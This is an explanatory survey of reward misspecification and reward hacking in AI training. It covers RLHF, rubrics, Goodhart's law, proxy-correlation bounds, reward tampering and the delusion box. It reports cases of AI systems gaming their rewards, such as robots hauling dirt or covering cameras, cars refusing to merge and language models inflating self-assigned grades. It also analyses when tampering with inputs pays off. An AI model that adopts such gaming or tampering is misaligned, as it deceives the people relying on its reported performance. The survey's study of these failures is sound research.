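# Proxy objectives and reward misspecification when people supply the feedback or the specification

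## How people give a machine a goal

A proxy objective is a quantity that a machine optimises in place of what its makers want. Developers of AI systems rely on proxy objectives because they cannot put what they want into a program directly. Instead, they write a scoring rule, rate the program's behaviour, or describe in words what it should do, and a training procedure then adjusts the program until it does well by that standard. The *intended outcome* is what the person wants to bring about. The *specification* is what the person supplies to convey it, such as a formula, a set of ratings or written instructions. *Misspecification* means that optimising the specification can produce behaviour the person did not intend.

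The worry is older than computers. In the legend, King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and his food and his daughter turn to gold too. Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, tells the story with a genie and treats it as misspecification, because the king described his preferences inaccurately and the genie optimised the description. Van Roy adds that the genie could have asked whether the king meant food too, treating the wish only as evidence of what he wanted.

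In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave a warning that AI researchers still quote. He wrote that people must make certain the purpose they give a machine is the one "which we really desire". The warning applies to machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for us to interfere efficiently once they are running. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. An owner who checked the warehouse every week could have stopped production in time, even with the same bad instruction.

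### From a wish to a policy

Suppose the owner of a household robot wants a clean room. The robot is similar to the office-cleaning robot that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used to illustrate how AI systems cause accidents. Part of what the owner wants can be lost at any of four steps between the wish and the robot's behaviour.

A robot's owner first has to say what they want. The instruction "Clean the room" doesn't mention that the vase should stay in one piece, or that the phone on the floor shouldn't be thrown out with the sweet wrappers. Amodei and colleagues point out that a goal covering one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about everything else in it. So if the robot can clean faster by knocking the vase over, it probably will.

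Next, the designer has to choose something to measure. The designer would like to maximise something like the owner's satisfaction after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the designer settles for a signal that is quick to check, such as whether the robot's camera detects visible dirt.

People must then turn the measurement into a score. In their standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) warn against scoring a cleaning agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up, because a clever agent would bring in dirt each morning and clean it up. The owner cares about how clean the floor is, but that is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

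The last step is training, which tries out behaviours and shifts towards those that scored well in the rooms where the robot practised. It may settle on mediocre behaviour, or on a habit that scores highly only in those rooms.

Some notation makes the dirt-hauling robot easier to see. A *state* describes the situation at one moment; for a robot vacuum cleaner it might be the position of the dirt and the furniture. An *action* is something the robot can do there. A *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and a *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state. Together with the way the world responds, these make up a Markov decision process:

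M = (S, A, T, R, γ)

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another, R is the reward function, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards over a whole run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and training searches for a policy that maximizes the expected return.

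Suppose the room holds three loads of dirt, the robot earns 1 for each load it cleans up, and γ is 0.9. A policy that cleans the three loads in three steps and then stops has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Another policy cleans the three loads, tips one back out, cleans it up again, and repeats those last two steps forever, earning 1 every second step. Its return is about 6.16. Given this reward function, the second policy is better, and a good enough training procedure will move towards it.

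In the standard framework, designers assume they can assign rewards so that completing the task earns the highest return. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) question this assumption in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, and they distinguish the rewards that would encourage the intended task from the rewards the agent receives. Researchers across the field make the same distinction between the *true reward*, a reward function assumed to express exactly what the person wants, and the *proxy reward*, which training optimises. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the true reward, as the dirt-hauling does. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, and showed that the conditions for a safe proxy are demanding.

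### Three ways to supply a goal

**A hand-written reward** works well when the goal is clearly defined. In chess, as Van Roy notes, a designer can assign 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to everything else. The queen needs no separate reward, because it matters only in helping the player win. Rewards for household work are harder to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to write a suitable function of the robot's sensor readings.

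**Comparisons and ratings** let people give a machine a goal without writing a reward function. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing program, and asked which clip was better. People typically took three to five seconds to answer. A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict their answers, and a second network learned a policy that scored well on the reward model while people continued to compare new clips. About an hour of human time was enough to teach behaviour such as a backflip, which had no obvious formula. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

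To get from choices to numbers, the researchers needed an assumption about how people choose. They used the logistic formula. If R(A) is the total reward that the model assigns to clip A, and R(B) the total for clip B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Equal totals give even odds. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its numbers until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward is a *latent variable*, a quantity that nobody observes and that must be inferred from the choices. Adding ten points to both clips changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the difference between the totals. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal the absolute level of a reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun,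 2026) explains. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI. Here the state is the user's prompt and the action is the model's whole reply. The work had three stages:

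1. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good replies, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked alternative replies, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences.
3. Reinforcement learning pushed the language model towards replies that the reward model scored highly.

In the third stage, developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting from the model produced in the first stage. Liu and colleagues note that without this penalty, the policy can drift away and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred replies from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They caution, however, that the procedure fits the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

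Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sort the problems with RLHF into those with the feedback, the reward model and the policy. They credit RLHF with reducing reward hacking compared with hand-written rewards. But the usual mathematics assumes that a person's desires fit some reward function, and the data record what that person approved of. The person may approve of something that isn't good, and a policy that optimises for approval will exploit such mistakes where it can.

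**Written specifications** include tests, rubrics and plain instructions. For mathematics and code, a program can check the final answer or run the code, and a pass earns the reward. Open-ended work has no such check, so developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a second language model marks as met or unmet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) calculates a score by adding the weights of the good features that are present and the bad features that are absent, then dividing by the total weight. Suppose the owner's rubric gives a weight of 5 to a dust-free floor, 3 to setting belongings aside and, as a bad feature, 2 to breaking anything. A robot that sweeps perfectly, breaks nothing and throws away the phone scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. Bleach stains on the carpet would not change the score, because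 the owner did not think to include them in the rubric.

A rubric score can be wrong because the grader gives credit for a criterion that the answer does not meet, or because the rubric omits something that matters. A better grader fixes only the first problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical and science questions, using a strong grader led to far fewer false credits than using a weak one. But judges that used the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader, while judges without the rubric preferred the model from before training.

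A rubric is usually written for one task. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) uses the term "constitution" for written general principles that apply to every prompt. An instruction a user types to a chatbot is also a specification, though it includes no numerical score. The model can follow it because earlier training taught it to follow instructions, often through comparisons like those Ouyang and colleagues used, so anything the raters overlooked can still affect how the model carries out the instruction.

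### Failures that look like misspecification

An agent can misbehave even when its specification is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated world whose task was to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, an expert bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that used the wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It still avoided obstacles skilfully but incurred repeated penalties, even though training had rewarded only the correct order. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The system learns from correct feedback, but the goal it learns to pursue matches the intended one only in the training situations.

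The household robot could fail in the same way. Suppose it trains in flats where every loose object is rubbish, under a reward function that would heavily penalise throwing out someone's belongings. Training never triggers that penalty, and in its first real home the robot throws out a phone. If the reward function had instead rewarded every object put in the bin, throwing out the phone would be a result of misspecification. We can tell the two failures apart by checking how the reward function scores throwing out the phone.

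The two failures are harder to tell apart in real systems. Shah and colleagues list the model that Ouyang and colleagues trained as a possible example of goal misgeneralization, because it gave informative answers even when they were harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) rightly calls this example speculative, since the fault lay in the feedback if raters gave such answers high marks. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the two failures can look alike when a designer's proxy works well in training and breaks down in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both can also occur together.

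*Reward tampering* is interference with the process that produces the reward, for instance by rewriting the program that computes it or by corrupting its inputs. Everitt and colleagues distinguish it from gaming a reward function that works as built, which is how the dirt-hauling robot gets its score. Usage varies. Skalse and colleagues count tampering as a special case of reward hacking, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats it as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list all three terms as synonymous or closely related. The distinction is still useful because securing the reward program against interference does not help if the reward function rewards the wrong thing. Some cases are borderline. A robot that covers its own camera so that it sees no dirt is corrupting an input, but it is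 also exploiting the designer's decision to base the reward on what the camera records.

Incompetence is the easiest failure to recognise. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This hurt its score much less than skilfully following the wrong bot, which incurred large penalties. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that giving a system a more accurate model of the world should reduce its fumbling, but can make matters worse if the system plans towards the wrong goal. The argument also applies to a misspecified reward, because a dirt-hauling robot hauls more dirt as it becomes more capable.

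### Where the specification and the wish part company

A proxy reward may correlate with the true reward in ordinary use but stop correlating once training optimizes it heavily. A reward computed from observations, such as a cleaning robot's camera images, depends on what the camera records rather than on the actual state of the room. Feedback from a person reflects what the evaluator believes happened, and even an honest evaluator can be mistaken. A designer may reward an instrumental goal, such as fetching the mop, as though it were the terminal goal, a clean floor. People also want some things that they cannot put into words or have not yet worked out for themselves. A robot can achieve literal satisfaction, meeting every condition its owner stated, and still leave the room in a state the owner would not call clean.

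## Why a proxy that correlates with the goal can fail when it is optimised

The correlation between a proxy and a goal describes the behaviour people have seen so far. Training on the proxy changes that behaviour, and the correlation may not hold for the new behaviour.

Suppose a household robot has enough battery for ten hours of work a week. It sweeps for a hours and tidies for b hours, and the result is worth √a + √b to its owner, so each extra hour on either job adds less than the hour before. The proxy counts only the hours of sweeping. Up to now the robot has always tidied for four hours and swept for anything from two to six. Over the five whole-hour cases in that range, the correlation between the proxy and the true value is 0.997. Training then pushes the sweeping up:

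| Sweeping (a) | Tidying (b) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Between (4, 4) and (6, 4) the robot uses idle hours for the extra sweeping, so tidying loses no time. After that, each extra hour of sweeping replaces an hour of tidying. The proxy still rises by one point an hour while the true value falls, slowly at first and then quickly, with 0.84 lost in the final hour. The best use of the ten hours is five on each job, which has a true value of 4.47, but that split has a lower proxy score than every row in the table except the first.

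This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In its usual wording, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Wang and colleagues explain how this happens with language models. Early in training, replies that score highly tend to be good. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards unusual replies that barely featured in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score.

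*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional variant comes from noise, because picking the option with the highest score also tends to pick one whose measurement error raised its score. In the extremal variant, extreme scores lie outside the range where the proxy tracked the goal, as with ten hours of sweeping. In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal only share a cause, so raising the proxy directly does nothing for the goal. In the adversarial variant, someone with other aims exploits the measure. Better measurement helps with noise, but it would not have helped the robot's owner, whose count of sweeping hours was exact.

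### Attributes the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a general version of the sweeping example. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them. The person gives the robot a proxy that includes fewer than L attributes and increases with each one it includes. The robot then raises the proxy's value little by little, indefinitely if necessary, until it reaches or approaches the highest value the resources allow.

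If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Ending at the minimum may not be a disaster. The robot in the example cannot tidy for fewer than zero hours, and its owner still gets 3.16. The theorem needs two further conditions for the person's utility to fall below any given level. Any sufficiently extreme change to the world must be either impossible or very bad, and a missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns satisfy the first condition if values and costs add up across attributes and no attribute reaches a point where raising it takes almost no resources. If the value gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute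 grows, putting everything into a few attributes must eventually lose more value than it adds.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, all of which compete for users' limited attention. The designer puts only revenue and engagement in the proxy, since revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises this proxy, the designer's utility rises, levels off and then drops quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also tried every other pair of attributes as the proxy, and each one eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

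They also show two ways to avoid this failure. If the robot can hold every attribute missing from the proxy at its starting level, a suitably built proxy rises only when the person's utility does. This is hard because the designer would have to protect things that nobody listed. Alternatively, the person can keep replacing the proxy as circumstances change, provided the robot moves slowly enough for them to react and doesn't interfere with the replacement.

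### Proxies that would be safe under any amount of optimisation

Omission is one kind of error. Skalse and colleagues asked whether a proxy with any error at all could be safe to optimise. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is the expected return. In other words, it is possible to switch policies, gain on the proxy and lose on the true reward. If no such switch exists, the pair is *unhackable*.

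Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy omits the kitchen and rewards only the attic and bedroom. As long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room, this proxy is unhackable, because a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true one. If the proxy also omits the bedroom, it becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have the two rooms clean.

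Even the proxy that omits one room fails once the robot may choose its actions at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks it below the attic robot even though its true reward is higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. A policy's return is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward for each multiplied by how often the policy reaches it. Return is therefore linear in these visit counts, and each reward function defines a direction in which return increases. When all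 stochastic policies are available, some have visit counts that can be changed slightly in any direction. Unless the two rewards point the same way, some such change raises one return and lowers the other.

Restricting the set of policies helps only if the restriction is severe. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy does not help, because some of them can still be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Considering only policies that are almost, but not fully, deterministic fails for the same reason. With a finite set of policies, such as all the fully deterministic ones, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The designer's own proxy may still be hackable, as the attic-only reward shows. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restricts the set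 to two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the current proxy, and proves a pair of rewards unhackable relative to those two.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not imply that hacking will occur. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy and a goal as a hackable pair even if they conflict only over some very good behaviour that scores low on the proxy and that training would never find. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

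### Nine flawed proxies

In 2022 there were many anecdotes about reward hacking but few systematic experiments. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted these proxies into three types.

| Type | What is wrong | Example | Proxies tested | Lowered true reward |
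|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Right quantities, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for acceleration, so cars emit more carbon | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | A different quantity stands in for the same concept | Average speed in place of commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | Right quantity, too small an area or period | Monitoring only highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets | 1 | 1 |

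For each of nine proxies, Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of very different sizes and then measured the true reward. Larger networks generally did better on the proxy, but with five of the proxies they did worse on the true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly as the networks got larger. Pan and colleagues called these sudden drops *phase transitions*.

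In one experiment with self-driving cars merging onto a highway, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was a short commute. Cars controlled by smaller networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Those controlled by larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. This left their passengers stuck but raised the average speed, because far more cars were already on the highway than on the ramp. In a COVID-19 simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. The proxy left out the political damage from imposing restrictions before the public could see a reason for them.

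Pan and colleagues tested whether a weak correlation between proxy and goal explained the failures. They measured the correlation for each policy early in training and at its highest proxy score. It was lower at the later point but still high, and only the average-speed proxy correlated negatively with the true reward. A positive correlation in the data therefore gave little protection against failure.

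Other proxies did no harm. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Better pilots survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards went up. With another Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth flying, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training did. Whether a reward is a proxy depends on somebody's goal. In the glucose experiment, the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient short of money, and the proxy was the risk to health. In later experiments by other researchers on a similar simulator, health was the goal and the cost of insulin was the flawed proxy.

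Pan and colleagues (2022) expected reward hacking to get worse as models grew, but later evidence is mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents on one set of tests they could see and another they couldn't. Nearly all the models did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller drop in score on the hidden tests, though even the strongest had some drop. The tasks probably explain the difference between the two studies. In the 2022 traffic task, a car that waits on the ramp raises average speed by lengthening someone's commute, so getting better at the proxy works against the goal. In coding, a correct program passes both sets of tests, so a stronger model can get full marks without a shortcut.

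However, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) again found thresholds. In the environment it studied, hacking appeared only above a certain model size, and only in models with a measurable ability to reason about what the evaluator would accept. In three model families of 7 to 8 billion parameters, versions trained to follow instructions scored higher on this ability than the base versions, for example 0.82 against 0.65 for Llama 3. Safety behaviour partly kept the ability from leading to open hacking.

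### Correlation relative to known behaviour

The correlation between a proxy and the true reward depends on the behaviour over which it is measured. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines reward hacking relative to a *reference policy*, such as ordinary human driving or a chatbot before reinforcement learning. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, and it makes the reference policy's true reward the threshold below which a result counts as a failure.

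The definition also leads to a guarantee. Measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Let χ² be a measure of how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the reference mix. Then, for any policy that stays within situations and actions the reference policy sometimes produces,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

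With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a larger move, with χ² = 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer rules out a loss. So Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies to maximise the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the reference mix. They compared this penalty with the usual one in RLHF, which measures only how the policy's choice of action differs from the reference policy's in each situation. The table gives median true reward (higher is better).

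| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Usual penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
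| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, all five policies ended up worse than the reference. The glucose results show why looking only at actions can be a mistake. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost normal at any one moment, but over many hours the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Small differences don't build up this way when a chatbot gives a single reply, so in that case the two approaches differ only in how harshly they penalise rare outputs.

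These figures flatter the method somewhat, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its true reward, which a designer normally cannot see. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, made this criticism and proposed an alternative. Their method considers every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy, finds the one under which the current policy does worst, and trains the policy to do better on it. In the same units, their guarantee is

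true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

For r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, this gives 0.8 instead of 0.5. At χ² = 4 it gives −0.24, hardly better than the earlier result for the same χ².

In tests on the same five kinds of setting, the new method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and stayed competitive on the true reward. In the traffic and pandemic settings, its results also varied less when the researchers changed the assumed correlation. Part of the advantage came from more thorough training of the network that estimates how far a policy has moved, since the older method also improved with that change. A variant that assumed the true reward was a weighted sum of a known set of features lost some of its advantage when the true reward included a feature outside that set.

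I would be cautious about the worst-case scores, though. The researchers left out runs that reached situations the reference policy never visits, where the proxy's correlation guarantees nothing, and reported separately how often these occurred. They also had no principled way to choose r.

A learned reward model raises the same difficulty, because developers usually test it on a fixed set of examples. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, compared a reward model's average error with the resulting policy's *regret*, the true return it loses relative to the best policy. A low enough average error does guarantee low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic datasets for which regret can still be high. Suppose one action in 10,000 in the data is throwing out a phone, and the reward model overrates it by 10 points while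 getting everything else right. The average error is only 0.001, yet a policy trained on that model may throw out phones whenever it can. Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems persist with the kind of penalty used in RLHF. (Slight errors can also do severe damage when a reward treats a means as the end, as a three-state example will show later.)

Experiments with language models fit this result. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models tended to cause reward hacking if they were accurate on other models' replies but inaccurate on replies from the model being trained. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the public benchmark RewardBench2 correlated negatively with the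 policy's eventual performance, and accuracy on prompts like those in training was a much better predictor.

### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

One reasonable objection is that imperfect proxies usually work. Four of the nine proxies in the 2022 experiments did no harm as networks grew, and people preferred the replies of the RLHF model that Ouyang and colleagues trained. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a single score can perfectly represent the ordering a particular task needs, so reducing a goal to a number does not necessarily lead to hacking. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that misspecified objectives could be catastrophic, but they agree that most known examples are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective.

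I think the reply is right under certain conditions. Diminishing returns can help if the proxy covers whatever is in shortest supply. If the household robot starts with two hours of sweeping and eight of tidying, worth 4.24, rewarding only sweeping increases the total value until the robot spends five hours on each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version, in which the proxy consists of the attributes that currently bring the most value per unit of resource. Small improvements in such a proxy are real improvements, provided the robot sacrifices other attributes only to free the resources those improvements need. Past the even split, rewarding only sweeping reduces the total value, so somebody has to notice and change the proxy.

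Limiting the optimisation is another way to stay in the safe region. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule that stops training before the true reward can start to fall. The rule worked in every experiment, but because it is conservative, it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

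Staying near known behaviour also limits how much a policy can improve, by an amount that varies a lot between tasks. In the glucose simulator, the best penalised policy came close to one trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the best penalised policy scored −10.24, compared with −12.26 for the reference policy and −2.65 for a policy trained on the true reward, so most of the possible improvement lay in behaviour that the penalty discouraged.

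This failure matters because people often want AI systems to find strategies that nobody has tried. Marklund and colleagues analyse an agent that knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward, where the reward depends only on outcomes. Their baseline is the best policy that uses no information about the world or the designer's wishes. For instance, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, useless but safe. Under their conditions, a highly capable agent does far worse than this baseline unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

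The proof does not establish when real systems will meet those conditions, and finding the right limit is a separate practical problem. A designer who tracked only average speed in the traffic simulator would have seen steady progress as the networks grew, even at the size where the cars stopped merging.

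## Rewards computed from observations

A reward can depend on the state of the world or on observations, which are what a sensor or camera registers. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) write the intended reward, which depends on the state, as R\*(s). They write the implemented reward, which depends on observations and is the only one used in training, as R̃(o). The two are linked by O(o | s, a), the probability of each observation o when action a has led to state s.

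Suppose the household robot earns 1 whenever its camera shows no dirt.

| State of the room | Camera registers | Reward on the state | Reward on the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor clean, lens clear | No dirt | 1 | 1 |
| Floor dirty, lens clear | Dirt | 0 | 0 |
| Floor dirty, lens covered | No dirt | 0 | 1 |
| Dirt behind the sofa, lens clear | No dirt | 0 | 1 |

A clean floor and a dirty floor with the lens covered earn the same observed reward. If two states s₁ and s₂ produce the same observation, R̃ must return the same value for both, whatever function the designer writes. If the sensor is noisy, two states that produce the same distribution of observations earn the same average reward. The problem also arises without any interference from the robot, as with the dirt behind the sofa, which the camera doesn't reach even when it works as built.

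Designers use observations because they can measure them. In a simulator, a program can look up the position of every object, but a real room has no such record. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives two everyday examples of substitute measurements: running test cases instead of checking that a program always behaves as intended, and measuring time spent on a website instead of user satisfaction.

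Robots often judge their own success from observations. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated a two-armed robot with a success check that used only readings from its joints. Of 500 cube transfers that passed the check, 238 had failed, as had 159 of the 500 passing attempts to insert a peg into a socket. A stricter check would have passed fewer failures, so these rates don't carry over to real robots. In a training set, though, each of those failures would count as an example of success.

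### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an ideally rational agent would do if it could edit its own inputs. They imagined a device, the *delusion box*, that sits between the agent and the rest of the world and applies a function d to each observation before the agent receives it. The agent chooses d as part of each action. At the start, d leaves observations unchanged.

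Their reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of the observation. It can therefore program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Per step, using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes that the agent would earn a full 1 in a world with no box. Using the box is better once

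P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that it exists, if not sooner. For an agent that averages 0.9, the threshold is about 91%.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box. One has a goal defined on its observations, so it programs the box to show the shortest sequence that counts as success. The other earns utility by predicting its next observation, so it makes the box produce something easy to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use it, because it values observations that rule out many of its hypotheses about the world, and a feed it wrote itself rules out very few.

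The argument assumes an agent with unlimited computing power that has explored enough to become nearly certain about the box. It also assumes that the agent loses nothing by using the box and that the rest of the world can't read the box's program. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", because not all of the arguments are full proofs. They also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's code. In the simple case they analysed, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. So an agent with a delusion box might not sit idle, because it would still have to protect itself.

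Africa and Ting proved a related result for agents that act in steps and see only part of the state. It has three conditions:

- A manipulating action yields the maximum reward of 1 in every state.
- Ordinary work on the task yields at most some average r_task, which is below 1.
- The manipulating action is always available.

Manipulating then beats any task action by at least 1 − r_task. Manipulating forever earns the maximum reward, so an agent that spends one step on the task loses reward it can never recover. The second condition is strict. In the table above, a robot with a clean floor earns 1 without touching the lens, so the result doesn't apply directly, although covering the lens could still earn more reward if the floor kept getting dirty.

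To test the idea, Africa and Ting trained two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions and then grade their own answers. When this self-assigned grade was the reward, one model's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. With outside grading, its accuracy was about 0.20. The incentive explains only part of the inflated grades, because on summaries, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not affect it.

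These proofs concern the best possible policy, but training can go wrong even where tampering is a poor choice. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in a small grid world to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and also rewarded them for relieving three simulated needs. Some agents had an extra action that reset the needs to zero, so they were rewarded for relief although nothing useful had happened. An episode that failed the task could earn at most 0.75 in total, while solving it could earn at least 1.46 on each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked. Yet only 2 of 80 runs with the extra action solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, and they did not learn to tamper well either. With a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the action, every run solved the task.

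### Utility over a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that the fault lies in defining utility on observations. An agent can instead learn a model of the world from its history of actions and observations, and its utility can then depend on the state of that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

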